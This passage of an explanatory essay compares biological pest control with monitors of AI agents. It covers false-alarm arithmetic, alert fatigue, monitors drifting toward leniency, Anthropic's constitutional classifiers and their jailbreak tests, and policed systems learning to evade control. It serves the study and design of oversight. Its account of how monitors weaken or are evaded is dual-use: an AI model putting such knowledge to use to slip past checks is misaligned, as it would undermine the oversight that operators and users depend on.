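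In 1952 Paul-Félix Armand-Delille, a retired French physician, made a decision of this kind for most of western Europe. He had read about Australia's success with myxoma virus and wanted to get rid of the rabbits on his estate at Maillebois, west of Paris. In June he injected two wild rabbits with virus from a laboratory in Lausanne, believing that the estate was enclosed well enough to contain the disease. Within six weeks 98% of the estate's rabbits were dead, and within four months someone had found an infected carcass 50 kilometres away.

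The virus spread through western Europe, and people sometimes helped it deliberately, as when it was introduced to Britain in 1953. *Myxoma Virus and the Leporipoxviruses* (Kerr, Liu and colleagues, 2015) cites estimates that it killed 90 to 95% of wild rabbits in France and 99% in the United Kingdom. Efforts to stop it failed. Farmers and foresters were delighted, but rabbit hunters were furious, and people who bred rabbits for meat and fur lost animals too. A court fined Armand-Delille 5,000 francs in 1955, and the next year a senior figure from the French forestry service gave him a gold medal.

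Host-range testing would not have prevented this, because the virus killed its intended target and did not harm most other animals. Armand-Delille had weighed the harms and benefits only for his own land. Rabbits were an invasive pest in Australia, but they were native to parts of Europe, where other people and animals depended on them. *Exploring Host–Pathogen Interactions through Biological Control* notes that in Spain the loss of rabbits, to this virus and to a later disease, left less food for the Iberian lynx.

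Even the virus's narrow host range did not last. In Europe it evolved into a variant that also kills hares, which appeared in Spain in 2018, 66 years after the release. The variant reached Austria in 2025, where Auer, Kugler and colleagues (2026), in *Outbreak of an Emerging Recombinant of Myxoma Virus ha‐MYXV*, identified the disease in 235 of 272 dead hares sent in by hunters and others. The Czech Republic, Slovakia and Hungary reported it later that year. No test on the 1952 virus could have revealed an ability it did not yet have. Such shifts seem to be rare among the insects used against weeds, but they are a reason to repeat host-range tests after the control organism, or the policing system, has changed.

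A company that runs a monitor for many customers is in a position somewhat like Armand-Delille's. Code that breaks into computers is a threat to most customers, but a security firm works with it routinely. If the company consults only the majority and sets one rule for everyone, the monitor may put the security firm out of business even when it works as designed.

### Software sent to fight software

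Two well-known accidents show how these problems arise in computing. In both, software acted on other software without waiting for a person, though neither involved modern AI.

In August 2003 a worm called Blaster copied itself from computer to computer through a flaw in Microsoft Windows. About a week later, an unknown programmer released a second worm, Welchia, to fight it. Welchia entered through the same flaw, deleted Blaster, downloaded Microsoft's fix for the flaw and restarted the machine. Its copies then sent out so many probes in search of more computers that they clogged whole networks. Welchia disrupted Air Canada's check-in system, and for several hours the US State Department could not use its system for checking visa applicants.

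Welchia had a narrower target than the cane toad, and its author programmed it to delete itself when the computer's clock reached 2004. But that date was months away, and the worm congested networks within hours. The author also had no permission to enter or restart anyone's computer. A trial on one machine would have seemed successful, because the worst harm came from thousands of copies searching at once and could only have shown up on a network. An automated defender that scans for weaknesses calls for the same caution, because many copies running at once may do harm that a single copy would not.

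The second accident involved security software that customers had chosen to install. CrowdStrike, an American company, makes software that watches for attacks from deep inside Windows, where an error can crash the whole computer. On July 19, 2024, the company sent customers a new set of detection rules. The rules called for 21 pieces of information, but the software supplied only 20, and trying to read the missing one crashed the computer. Earlier tests had not revealed the mismatch because no previous rule had needed the 21st piece.

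CrowdStrike withdrew the faulty file after 78 minutes. By then it had crashed about 8.5 million computers, according to Microsoft's estimate. Many crashed again whenever they restarted, so they could not download the correction and someone had to repair them by hand. Delta Air Lines alone cancelled about 7,000 flights over the following days.

CrowdStrike could recall its update, which nobody could do with the toads, but the recall did not undo the damage. Sending the update to fewer machines at first would have helped far more. If the company had started with 1% of the computers and waited an hour, the same fault would have crashed roughly 85,000 of them instead of 8.5 million. CrowdStrike has since moved to releasing such updates in stages. Staging delays protection for the machines that get the update last, so an owner may reasonably use shorter stages during an active attack, but skipping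 them altogether exposes every machine at once to any serious mistake in the update.

### False accusations

Crashes are easy to see, but when an accusation is wrong, the person accused may be the only one who knows. Teachers and students have found this with detectors of AI-written text, which look for the work of an AI system but leave a person to answer for the result.

Early AI-text detectors were often wrong, and more often about some writers than others. In 2023 Weixin Liang and colleagues at Stanford ran seven of them on 91 essays from an English exam for non-native speakers. On average, the detectors wrongly classed 61% of the essays as AI-written, but they made few such mistakes with essays by American schoolchildren. They tended to treat predictable wording as a sign of AI, and people writing in a second language often stick to common words.

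Some detectors of AI writing have improved a great deal. In 2025 the economists Brian Jabarian and Alex Imas compared three commercial detectors and a free one on a large collection of human and AI writing, with a strict limit of wrongly flagging no more than 0.5% of human texts. One commercial detector could meet this limit without missing much more AI writing, and the other three detectors could not. The general claim that AI detectors don't work is therefore out of date, but a school that picks a detector without checking its error rate could still end up with a poor one.

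Even a low false-alarm rate produces many false labels when a detector checks many papers. Vanderbilt University turned off its detector in 2023 after considering the effect of the vendor's claimed 1% false-alarm rate. The university had submitted 75,000 papers to the vendor the year before, so the detector might have falsely labeled about 750 of them as AI-written. A student accused of using AI also has little evidence to dispute, because the detector produces only a score, whereas a student accused of copying can ask to see the original.

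The averages hide a difference like the one between the two lizards. Suppose a monitor wrongly flags 1,000 of a million harmless actions, or 0.1%, and half of those flags fall on a group responsible for 1% of the actions. That group has 500 of its 10,000 actions flagged, or 5%, while the rate for everyone else is about 0.05%. The owner's summary still shows 0.1%, and most users would truthfully report that the monitor never causes them trouble.

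### Nine real alarms and a thousand false ones

False alarms become a bigger problem as the behavior a monitor looks for becomes rarer. Suppose AI agents at a company take 1,000,000 actions a day, of which 10 are harmful. A monitor catches 90% of the harmful actions and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. Each day it raises 9 true alarms and about 1,000 false ones, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred is real.

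In general, if *p* is the share of actions that are harmful, *s* the share of harmful actions that the monitor catches, and *f* the share of harmless actions that it flags, then

share of alarms that are real = *ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

When harmful actions are very rare (*p* is tiny), the share of alarms that are real depends far more on the false-alarm rate *f* than on the detection rate *s*. Even if a monitor caught all 10 harmful actions, only about 1% of its alarms would be real. For half of its alarms to be real, the monitor could flag no more than about 9 harmless actions in a million.

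A laboratory test can hide this when harmful actions make up a much larger share of the test set than of real use. With a test set of 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless actions, the same monitor raises 900 true alarms and one false one, so 99.9% of its alarms are real.

If each alarm takes three minutes to review, the company needs about 50 hours of work a day to find nine harmful actions. Reviewers who see a hundred false alarms for every real one will probably start approving flagged actions without checking them. An owner can reduce the load by narrowing what the monitor examines, adding a second check, or both. The table below uses invented figures. The narrower monitor examines only the riskiest 5% of actions, such as deleting data or sending it outside the company, and these include 9 of the 10 harmful ones. The second check examines only the actions the monitor flags, keeps 95% of the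 true alarms and dismisses 90% of the false ones.

| Arrangement | True alarms a day | False alarms a day | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor alone | 9.0 | 1,000 | 0.9% |
| With a second check | 8.6 | 100 | 8% |
| With a narrower scope | 8.1 | 50 | 14% |
| With both | 7.7 | 5 | 61% |

With both changes, false alarms fall by a factor of 200, but the company misses 2.3 harmful actions a day instead of 1. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much damage those actions can do. If one of them could empty the company's bank account, the owner might prefer to pay for more reviewers.

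Narrowing a monitor's scope works only if its owner knows where harm is likely. If the riskiest 5% of actions contained just half of the harmful ones, the narrower monitor would catch 4.5 a day and its owner would see no sign of the rest. Occasionally checking a random sample of the other 95% takes little effort and can reveal that the scope is wrong, but harmful actions are so rare there that finding one will take a long time. The owner can also limit what the monitor may do, which is often easier to accept than limiting what it examines. A monitor that reads everything but can stop only payments can disrupt far less than one that can stop any action.

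The second check helps to the extent that it makes different mistakes from the first. If it uses the same model and the same information, it may flag the same harmless actions and so dismiss few false alarms. It also misses some harmful actions that the first check caught, as the second pass in Claude Code's monitor did. A second check is likely to be more useful if it draws on other evidence, such as whether the user had asked for the deletion.

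A reversible response doesn't change any of the numbers in the table, but it reduces the harm from each false alarm. If the original monitor ends an agent's session whenever it flags something, and each wrongly ended session loses two hours of work, a thousand false alarms a day waste 2,000 hours. If the monitor instead pauses the action and asks the user, which takes one minute each time, they waste about 17 hours. Both responses stop the harmful actions, though pausing does so only if the user reads the question before answering it.

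The effects of some pauses are hard to reverse, however. Holding a payment for a day may mean a missed deadline, and pausing the software that runs a hospital's pumps could do more harm than most attacks. The owner has to decide in advance what happens when nobody answers. The right default may be to block a mass deletion but let a routine backup go ahead.

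## Predict whether the policing system will become more lenient

A monitor rarely keeps the settings it launched with. Its owner may raise a threshold after a week of complaints, exempt a busy team or drop a slow check, and a year later the monitor may let through much that it would once have stopped. Organisms used for biological control can also become less harmful to their targets. The best-studied case is myxoma virus, which became less deadly soon after its release in Australia. Biologists call this *attenuation*, the evolution of lower *virulence*. Virulence is how severely an infection harms its host, usually measured by the share of infected animals that die and how quickly they die.

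### Myxoma virus after 1950

Myxoma virus comes from South America, where it causes little more than a lump in the skin of its natural host, a forest rabbit called the tapeti. In European rabbits it causes myxomatosis, a usually fatal disease of the whole body. In 1950 Australian scientists injected wild rabbits with the virus at five sites in the Murray Valley. It spread poorly and appeared to die out, much as it had in earlier trials, but it reappeared that December. Floods had let mosquitoes breed in normally dry country, and the mosquitoes carried the virus across much of south-eastern Australia in a single summer. Some places lost 99% or more of their rabbits.

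The released strain of myxoma virus killed about 99.8% of the rabbits it infected. *Evolutionary History and Attenuation of Myxoma Virus on Two Continents* (Kerr, Ghedin and colleagues, 2012) reports that slightly milder strains became the most common ones in the field within two years, even though people kept releasing the deadlier virus. These milder strains still killed 90 to 99% of infected rabbits, but they had an advantage because the rabbits took longer to die. The virus does not multiply inside mosquitoes, which carry it on their mouthparts from a sore on one rabbit to the next rabbit they bite. Mosquitoes can therefore spread it only while the infected rabbit is alive and its skin is full of virus. The original strain killed in about 10 to 12 days, which left them little time.

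The virologist Frank Fenner and his colleagues tracked the change by injecting field samples of the virus into groups of laboratory rabbits, usually five or six, and sorting the samples into grades.

| Grade | Share of infected laboratory rabbits that die | Average survival time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Over 99% | 13 days or less |
| 2 | 95–99% | 14–16 days |
| 3A | 90–95% | 17–22 days |
| 3B | 70–90% | 23–28 days |
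| 4 | 50–70% | 29–50 days |
| 5 | Under 50% | Not defined |

Grade 1 viruses soon became rare. For the next thirty years most Australian samples were grade 3, so the typical strain killed between 70 and 95% of laboratory rabbits.

Experiments with mosquitoes help explain why the virus settled there. Researchers let mosquitoes feed on the sores of laboratory rabbits infected with viruses of grade 1, 4 or 5, and found that those that fed on grade 4 sores were the most likely to pass the virus on. Grade 1 quickly reached high levels in the skin but killed the rabbit early, while the rabbit's immune system soon brought grade 5 under control. The only grade 5 virus tested reaches unusually low levels in the skin, as Kerr and colleagues point out in their 2015 review, so the result may understate how well very mild viruses spread.

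Researchers combed fleas off infected wild rabbits between 8 and 28 days after infection and let the fleas feed on healthy rabbits. The best sources of virus were rabbits that had a grade 3A virus, stayed ill for several weeks and then died. Rabbits that recovered were poor sources, even if they had the same 3A virus, probably because they had already cleared most of it from their skin. A strain could therefore spread better by killing more slowly, but not by letting its hosts survive.

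Europe provided a second test after 1952, with a different starting strain, a different climate and some different insects. In Britain, researchers found a grade 3 virus about a year after the first outbreak, and by 1962 grade 3 made up 64% of 222 samples. This closely repeated the Australian result, which was therefore unlikely to be a fluke. But the British virus did not keep getting milder. By 1981 more than 90% of the samples tested were grade 2 or 3A, which implies that they killed over 90% of laboratory rabbits (Kerr, Cattadori and colleagues, 2017, *Genomic and phenotypic characterization of myxoma virus from Great Britain*).

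Some later viruses are deadlier than the ones people released. A Yorkshire virus tested in the 2017 study killed laboratory rabbits in 9.1 days on average, compared with 12.5 days for the strain that started the European epidemic. Kerr, Cattadori and colleagues (2022), in *Divergent Evolutionary Pathways of Myxoma Virus in Australia*, found that an Australian virus from 2014 killed just as fast. The disease had also changed. Many rabbits showed few of the usual swellings, then suddenly collapsed with fluid in their lungs, bacteria throughout their organs and hardly any immune response. The researchers suspect the virus evolved to suppress inflammation in the skin, which lets it persist there longer, and that in some strains this also leaves the rabbit defenceless against bacteria.

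This makes the old and new grades hard to compare. How soon a rabbit dies now depends partly on whether bacteria invade, which is somewhat random. One Australian virus scored grade 3A in one trial and grade 1 in the next. Mild strains also persisted. A virus from Wonga Park in Victoria counted as fatal in five of six susceptible rabbits, but in none of six from a partly resistant line.

### Why parasites need not become harmless

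Many people concluded from the first few years of this story that parasites evolve to spare their hosts. *Virulence evolution of a salmonid virus following a host jump* (2025) describes how the myxoma case became the textbook example and helped the idea that new diseases may grow milder become widely accepted. The tapeti seemed to show where the process was heading, since it and the virus coexist with little harm to either.

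In 1965 Fenner and Francis Ratcliffe more cautiously outlined two possible futures. Rabbits might become so resistant that the disease caused only a lump in the skin, as in the tapeti, or resistance might level off while the virus remained deadly enough to spread well. Fifty years later, Kerr and colleagues' review found very little evidence of the harmless form and some evidence that grades 1 and 2 had become more common.

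The ecologists Robert May and Roy Anderson explained in 1983 why parasites don't always evolve towards harmlessness. A parasite should do so if harming its host makes no difference to how fast it spreads. But the virus in a rabbit's skin both makes the rabbit infectious and helps make it ill, so a strain that produces much less of it spares the rabbit but barely spreads.

### The trade-off model

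Suppose a strain kills infected rabbits at a rate of *a* per day, and they recover or die of other causes at a rate of *g* per day. An infected rabbit then stays infectious for 1/(*g* + *a*) days on average. The number of new infections it causes is its daily transmission rate multiplied by this period.

If the transmission rate were the same for every strain, the best strain would be the one that never killed, with *a* = 0. Suppose instead that transmission rises with the square root of *a*, so that deadlier strains spread faster but each further increase brings a smaller gain. Then

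spread is proportional to √*a* / (*g* + *a*).

Setting the derivative to zero gives *g* + *a* = 2*a*, so the best strain has *a* = *g*. If *g* is 0.05 a day, the best *a* is also 0.05. The table lists transmission and spread for this strain and three others, relative to the best strain's values.

| Death rate *a* (per day) | Share of infected rabbits it kills | Infectious period | Transmission rate | Total spread |
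|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 17% | 16.7 days | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| 0.05 | 50% | 10 days | 1 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 80% | 4 days | 2 | 0.80 |
| 0.8 | 94% | 1.2 days | 4 | 0.47 |

The deadliest strain in the table transmits four times as fast as the best one, but only for a little more than a day. The mildest strain has plenty of time to transmit but too little virus to do it well.

If the rabbits evolve resistance, the best value of *a* rises. Suppose every strain comes to kill them at half its former rate. The best strain still kills these rabbits at 0.05 a day, but its *a*, measured in unselected rabbits, is now 0.1. In the laboratory, it would kill 67% of unselected rabbits instead of 50%. A researcher might report that the virus had become more dangerous, even though wild rabbits would be dying at the same rate as before they became resistant.

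This probably explains why grade 3 dominated in the field although grade 4 spread best in laboratory rabbits. In the simulations that Kerr and colleagues review, grade 4 wins where rabbits have no resistance and grade 3B where they have more. It may also explain why grades 1 and 2 later returned, because the rabbits kept becoming more resistant. Over time, researchers needed more virulent viruses to test wild rabbits, according to *Quantifying resistance to myxomatosis in wild rabbits produces novel evolutionary insights* (2023).

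The result depends heavily on the square root, which is only an illustration. If transmission rises in proportion to *a* to the power *k*, with *k* between 0 and 1, the best strain has *a* = *kg*/(1 − *k*) and kills a share *k* of the rabbits it infects. The square root therefore gives 50%. The 70 to 95% that the Australian grades imply would require *k* between 0.7 and 0.95. If *k* is 1 or more, there is no best value, and a deadlier strain always beats a milder one. The model shows how a parasite can settle at an intermediate level of harm, but that could mean killing 10% of infected rabbits or 95%, and only measurements of transmission can establish which.

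### A rabbit virus that stayed lethal

Rabbit haemorrhagic disease virus, Australia's other rabbit virus, is a harder test for the model. It was first identified in China in 1984 and kills susceptible rabbits within 24 to 60 hours of infection. If killing a host quickly is a handicap, this virus should have become milder too.

Rabbit haemorrhagic disease virus reached the Australian mainland by accident. Scientists were testing it in quarantine pens on Wardang Island, 4 km off the coast of South Australia, when it began spreading between pens in September 1995. By late October it was killing rabbits more than 300 km from the island. Rabbit numbers fell by 60% nationwide, according to *Rabbit haemorrhagic disease* (Schwensow, Cooke and colleagues, 2014). *Comparative Epidemiology of Rabbit Haemorrhagic Disease Virus Strains from Viral Sequence Data* reports average reductions of 67% in drier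 areas and 28% in wetter ones. A harmless relative of the virus is common in the wetter areas and gives rabbits some temporary protection.

Strive (2015) reports in *The co-evolutionary arms-race between rabbits and their viruses in Australia* that sixteen years after its release, rabbit haemorrhagic disease virus had not quickly become less virulent, as myxoma virus had. It may even have become deadlier. In *Increased virulence of rabbit haemorrhagic disease virus associated with genetic resistance*, Elsworth, Cooke and colleagues (2014) compared viruses collected at one site over several years and found that virulence had risen, probably because the rabbits there were becoming resistant.

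The leading explanation is that dead rabbits spread this virus. Blowflies feed on the carcasses and leave droppings and regurgitated food on plants that other rabbits eat. One of these deposits can hold enough virus to infect a rabbit. The virus survives for up to nine days in a fly and months in a carcass in a cool burrow. Researchers in South Australia found the virus in 70% of their fly samples, although they found carcasses in only 24% of their searches (*Surveillance of Wildlife Viruses*).

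Carcasses change the calculation, because death no longer ends transmission. Let *c* be the amount of spread from one carcass. Since the share of infected rabbits that die is *a*/(*g* + *a*), the formula becomes

spread is proportional to (√*a* + *ca*) / (*g* + *a*).

If a carcass spreads as much virus as a live rabbit infected with the old best strain did, the best *a* rises from 0.05 to 0.13, and the virus kills 72% of the rabbits it infects. If a carcass spreads five times as much, the best *a* is about 1.35 and the virus kills 96%.

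Carcass spread could therefore explain the lasting lethality, but the evidence shows only that carcasses can pass on the virus, not how much of the spread they account for. Schwensow and colleagues favour another explanation, also involving flies, which is that flies connect even distant groups of rabbits, so the virus rarely has to survive in any one group. At Turretfield, a research site north of Adelaide, the viruses in one year's outbreak were seldom closely related to those of the year before, so they had probably come from elsewhere. A strain that keeps its hosts alive gains little if flies bring in a faster strain that infects every susceptible rabbit first. *Exploring Host–Pathogen Interactions through Biological Control* called the reasons for the difference between the two viruses "currently unclear". Both explanations may be right, and no evidence since then clearly distinguishes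 between them.

Lethality was also a poor predictor of which strain would prevail. In 2017 Australia released K5, a Korean variant of the virus, nationwide to boost the fading effect of the first strain. K5 kept circulating in Western Australia, according to *Utilizing Molecular Epidemiology and Citizen Science for the Surveillance of Lagoviruses*. But when researchers released it at 13 sites in the Adelaide Hills, rabbit numbers rose by an average of 65.5% over the next two weeks, much as they did at sites without it. *The impact of integrating rabbit haemorrhagic disease virus (K5) release with pindone* suggests that many of the rabbits were already immune or young enough to be naturally protected.

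RHDV2, a distinct form of the virus that emerged in Europe in 2010, had already appeared in Australia in May 2015 without any official release. Early reports suggested that it was milder. Hall, Mahar and colleagues (2015) noted in *Emerging Rabbit Hemorrhagic Disease Virus 2 (RHDVb), Australia* that in one study it killed between 0 and 75% of mature rabbits, compared with more than 90% for older strains. RHDV2 still became dominant within 18 months, probably because it could infect rabbits immune to the older strains and kill very young ones.

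In *Sustained Impact of RHDV2 on Wild Rabbit Populations across Australia*, Ramsey, Patel and colleagues (2023) estimated that rabbit numbers at six sites were still 64% lower on average by 2022, though at one site the data were too uncertain to rule out no effect. Evidence reviewed in *Rabbit Haemorrhagic Disease Virus 2 (RHDV2; GI.2) in Ireland* indicates that RHDV2 has also become deadlier since it emerged. This increase came after it had outcompeted other strains by infecting more rabbits.

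### What keeps a monitor in use

A strain of virus becomes common by infecting more rabbits, but a monitor stays in use only as long as its operators choose to keep it. The operators care about what it catches, but also about false alarms, delay and cost, which usually increase with strictness.

This creates a trade-off much like the one in the model. A stricter monitor catches more attacks each day it runs, but its operators are more likely to loosen it or switch it off. If attacks are spread evenly over a year, a monitor that catches 95% of them while it runs but is switched off after two months stops 16% of the year's attacks, while one that catches 60% and runs all year stops 60%.

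Operators notice a monitor's false alarms more easily than the accidents it prevents. If a monitor wrongly interrupts a team five times a week and prevents one serious accident every two years, the team has about 520 needless interruptions for each accident it avoids. The team notices every interruption, but nobody may realize how bad the accident would have been. Unless someone checks what the monitor misses, most of the pressure will be to make it more lenient.

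Studies of *alert fatigue*, the tendency to ignore warnings after receiving too many, support this. In a 2006 review, Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues found that clinicians overrode 49% to 96% of drug safety alerts, often correctly, because the alert did not apply to the patient. Jessica Ancker and colleagues (2017) studied 112 primary-care clinicians and found that each additional reminder during a patient's visit made them about 30% less likely to accept one. Acceptance fell further when reminders were repeated. But the clinicians' response to a newly introduced alert did not decline over the following months, which suggests that repetition and irrelevance matter more than time.

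Anthropic's testers, by contrast, refused fewer dangerous commands as a session went on. They were working through a long run of mostly harmless requests, so the results don't show whether they refused less because they were tired or because so few requests were dangerous. The cause matters to an owner because shorter shifts would help with the first problem and better-targeted warnings with the second.

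People not only ignore alarms that annoy them but also disconnect them, which stops the monitoring entirely. Fazzini, Perkins and Grossman (2000) compared two types of smoke alarm in rural Alaskan homes. Ionisation alarms, which cooking sets off easily, gave more than eight times as many false alarms as photoelectric ones. After six months, households had disconnected 19% of the ionisation alarms and 4% of the photoelectric ones. Each village received only one type, so other differences between the villages may have contributed to the gap.

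Security teams sometimes disable part of a defence in the same way. In 2013, attackers stole about 40 million payment card numbers from the American retailer Target. Bloomberg Businessweek reported that Target's detection software had issued alerts and that nobody had acted on them in time. The software could also have deleted the attackers' program automatically, but the security team had turned that function off. It is reasonable to want a person to make such decisions, particularly with new software, but this works only if someone reads the alerts.

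But some leniency is an improvement. Staff at Boston Medical Center silenced low-priority heart alarms on one ward and changed others so that a nurse had to respond to them. Whalen and colleagues (2014) report that audible alarms fell from about 88,000 a week to about 10,000, with no reported harm to patients. A monitor that raises fewer alarms can provide better protection if the people responding start paying attention to those that remain. The owner therefore has to check which alarms disappeared before deciding whether a more lenient monitor is worse.

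Both kinds of change have happened in Claude Code. Users wrote rules to skip the old approval step, and Anthropic accepted that the newer monitor would miss more actions in return for far fewer false alarms. The company had measured both kinds of error when it chose the more lenient arrangement, which is much better than discovering the leniency after a year of small adjustments.

A policing system can also become stricter. An owner who has just suffered an expensive attack may tighten every setting and keep them tight until the memory fades. Much depends on whether the people affected by false alarms can do anything about them. A household can disconnect its smoke alarm, but a customer who dislikes a filter on a developer's servers can only complain or leave. Such a filter can stay strict for a reason a little like the one that may have kept rabbit haemorrhagic disease lethal. The disease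 can still spread after it kills a rabbit, much as the filter keeps running after a customer leaves. The strictness hurts the developer only when enough customers leave.

### When better technology removes the trade-off

Anthropic's constitutional classifiers are a good test because the company has published figures for more than one version. The classifiers screen users' messages to a Claude model and the model's replies, and block exchanges about a few very dangerous subjects, such as making chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic trains them on examples that a language model generates from a "constitution", which lists the kinds of content to allow and to block.

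*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a strict early prototype. In a two-month test, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more attacking it. None found a universal jailbreak, a single method that would get detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions. But the prototype refused too many harmless requests and cost too much to run, so Anthropic developed a version acceptable to customers.

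That version let through 4.4% of 10,000 machine-written jailbreak attempts, compared with 86% for the same model without classifiers. It refused 0.38 percentage points more ordinary requests and used 23.7% more computing power. Anthropic then invited the public to attack a demonstration for a week in February 2025. Of 339 participants, four got through all eight levels, one of them with a universal jailbreak. The two challenges had different questions, rules and participants, so comparing them cannot show how much protection was lost in the change, but the results fit the prediction that the strictest version will not last.

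Up to this point the story resembles the early years of myxoma virus, but *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor that does not follow that pattern. It judges each reply together with the conversation that led to it, whereas the earlier version examined replies separately. This made the system harder to beat, but on its own it would have raised running costs by about 50%. Anthropic avoided that increase by adding a first check that passes only suspicious exchanges to the larger classifier. This check adds very little work because it reads activations the model already produces while answering.

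Suppose that the first check adds 0.5% to the compute an exchange uses, the larger classifier adds 40%, and 2% of exchanges go on to the larger classifier. The average added compute is then 0.5% + 0.02 × 40%, or 1.3%, compared with 40% if the larger classifier ran on every exchange. The first check can also be fairly strict, because a false alarm sends the exchange to the larger classifier instead of causing a refusal.

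| | Version tested in 2025 | Successor in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Protection | Blocked 95.6% of 10,000 machine-written attempts | One high-risk weakness found in about 1,700 hours of attacks |
| Refusals of ordinary requests | 0.38 percentage points added | 0.05% of requests |
| Added computing cost | 23.7% | About 1% |

The two measures of protection are too different to show how much the catch rate improved, but refusals fell almost eightfold and computation more than twentyfold, while the system withstood a long series of attacks. A more lenient threshold would also have reduced refusals, but it would have let more attacks through and would not have reduced the computation the classifiers needed. In the model's terms, Anthropic changed the curve instead of moving along it. Photoelectric smoke alarms were a similar improvement on a smaller scale, since cooking fumes set them off less often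 without anyone having to lower their sensitivity.

Adding a second stage does not automatically have this effect. An attack gets through if either stage clears it, so two stages that each catch 95% of attacks would together catch only about 90% if their mistakes were unrelated. The new classifiers did better because their stages had better information. The last stage processed the whole conversation, and the first used activations that take almost no compute to read.

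An owner whose monitor now raises an eighth as many false alarms can leave the threshold alone and get fewer complaints, or tighten it until complaints return to their old level and catch more attacks. If the person who sets the threshold hears about every false alarm but hardly any missed attacks, that person will probably leave it alone. The owner can make this less likely to happen without a deliberate decision by setting a minimum catch rate before launch and testing the monitor against it after each change.

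## Predict whether the policed systems will learn to evade

A monitor can become less effective even if its settings stay the same, because the systems it polices may change. Its owner would then see fewer alarms, just as if misconduct had become rarer. Pests have escaped control organisms by changing, though much less often than they have escaped pesticides, and these exceptions help predict when evasion will happen.

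### Rabbits at Lake Urana

Australian rabbits became more resistant to myxoma virus while the virus itself was becoming milder. Researchers measured the rabbits' resistance at Lake Urana, in southern New South Wales, by infecting rabbits with no immunity from each new generation in the laboratory. They used the same strain, KM13, every time, so changes in the wild virus could not affect the result. Kerr and colleagues report that KM13 killed 90% of the rabbits at the start and 26% after seven yearly epidemics, or about seven rabbit generations.

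The rabbits still caught the virus, but they seem to have inherited a stronger early immune response, which limited the virus's spread through the body until slower defences could clear it. A more virulent strain could overcome this response, so the measured resistance depended on the strain researchers used.

KM13 was a fairly mild strain. *Quantifying resistance to myxomatosis in wild rabbits produces novel evolutionary insights* uses a scale on which the difference between a virus's virulence and a population's resistance gives the expected death rate. By that scale, the strain released in 1950 would still have killed about 94% of a population in which KM13 killed 26%. A researcher who tested only with the original strain would have seen hardly any change in those seven years. A monitor's owner can likewise keep a weaker version of the monitor and test both versions on new violations.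 If the weaker one starts to miss many more of them, the main one may soon do so too.

Resistance to the virus increased quickly for about ten years, stayed nearly flat for the next ten to fifteen, and then rose again after people introduced a flea that spreads the virus. A few years with little change therefore don't guarantee that a target has finished adapting.

### A weevil that escaped its wasp

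Pests develop resistance to insects used to control them much less often than they do to diseases. The best-documented case is the Argentine stem weevil, a small South American beetle first recorded in New Zealand in 1927. Its larvae tunnel through the stems of ryegrass, the country's main pasture grass, where insecticides hardly reach them. The damage can cost NZ$200 million a year.

In 1991 scientists introduced a wasp from the weevil's home range. The wasp lays an egg inside an adult weevil, which soon becomes sterile and dies when the wasp larva emerges, according to *Immune system modulation & virus transmission during parasitism*. The wasps are all female, and each produces daughters without mating, passing on nearly the same genes. Within a few years the wasps were parasitising 80 to 90% of the weevils in some places.

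*Intensified agriculture favors evolved resistance to biological control* (Tomasetto, Tylianakis and colleagues, 2017) compiles 21 years of records from 196 sites, based on dissections of about 11,000 weevils. Parasitism had fallen by 44%. At each site, the decline began about seven years (some 14 weevil generations) after the wasp's release and levelled off after about twelve years.

The most likely explanation for the decline is that a few weevils all over the country could already escape the wasp, and that they became more common wherever it arrived. The seven-year delay supports this because people had released the wasp in different regions in different years. A change in the weather or in farming practice would probably have affected many regions in the same calendar year, and a new mutation would have spread outward from one place. Tomasetto and colleagues found neither pattern. Rainfall,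 temperature, altitude and the number of wasps released did not explain the decline either.

Cage experiments support this. In *Apparent Acquired Resistance by a Weevil to Its Parasitoid*, Goldson and Tomasetto (2016) caged weevils and wasps with the kinds of grass that researchers had used in similar experiments in the 1990s.

| Grass in the cage | Weevils parasitised in the 1990s | Weevils parasitised in recent tests |
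|---|---|---|
| Perennial ryegrass | 74% | 39% |
| Hybrid ryegrass | 73% | 45% |
| Italian ryegrass | 70% | 73% |

The weevils escaped more often on the first two grasses but were as vulnerable as ever on Italian ryegrass, which is less common in New Zealand pastures, so their resistance depends on which grass they are on. *Plant-Mediated Behavioural Avoidance of a Weevil Towards Its Biological Control Agent* (Shields, Wratten and colleagues, 2022) reports that on hybrid ryegrass, in the last of four observation periods, about 33% of weevils were feeding when no wasp was present but only 15% when one was. Many also left the plant. A feeding weevil exposes soft gaps in its body through which the wasp can lay an egg, so a weevil that stops eating is safer. On Italian ryegrass, a food they favour, most stayed on the plant.

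Shields and colleagues had no weevils from before the wasp's arrival, so they could not test whether earlier generations were less evasive. The genetic evidence is also incomplete. *Genetic Diversity in Invasive Populations of Argentine Stem Weevil* (Harrop, Le Lec and colleagues, 2020) compared 95 parasitised weevils with 84 others and found no genetic difference between the groups. Some of the 84 had probably never met a wasp, which would make a difference hard to detect. The weevils did have a great deal of genetic variation, which selection could act on. Evolved resistance is still an inference, though the timing and the cage results support it strongly.

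The lucerne weevil, discovered in New Zealand in 1974, offers a useful contrast. It could cut the yield of young lucerne by up to 43%. In 1982 scientists released a related wasp that reproduces sexually, and it has controlled the weevil well enough that farmers rarely need insecticide. Sexual reproduction may explain this success, because it shuffles genes and gives a population more variants to select from, but the field figures usually compared with theory may cover too few generations to tell. The lucerne weevil has only one generation a year, while the stem weevil has two or three. The later of the two sets of figures dates from 12 years, or 12 generations, after the release, and control of the stem weevil had not begun to decline by its twelfth generation either.

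### The gap between pest and wasp

Casanovas, Goldson and Tylianakis (2018), in *Asymmetry in reproduction strategies drives evolution of resistance in biological control systems*, used a mathematical model to ask whether the wasps' ways of reproducing could explain the two outcomes. The model gives each species one trait. Let *n* be the pest's average ability to escape and *p* the wasp's average ability to overcome it. Then

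share of pests that are resistant = 1 − exp(−(*n* − *p*)²).

Only the gap between the two traits matters. The model starts with *n* at 1.0 and *p* at 0.9. The table compares a wasp that never changes with one that always stays 0.1 behind the pest.

| Pest's trait *n* | Resistant share if *p* stays at 0.9 | Resistant share if *p* stays 0.1 behind |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1% | 1% |
| 1.5 | 30% | 1% |
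| 2.0 | 70% | 1% |

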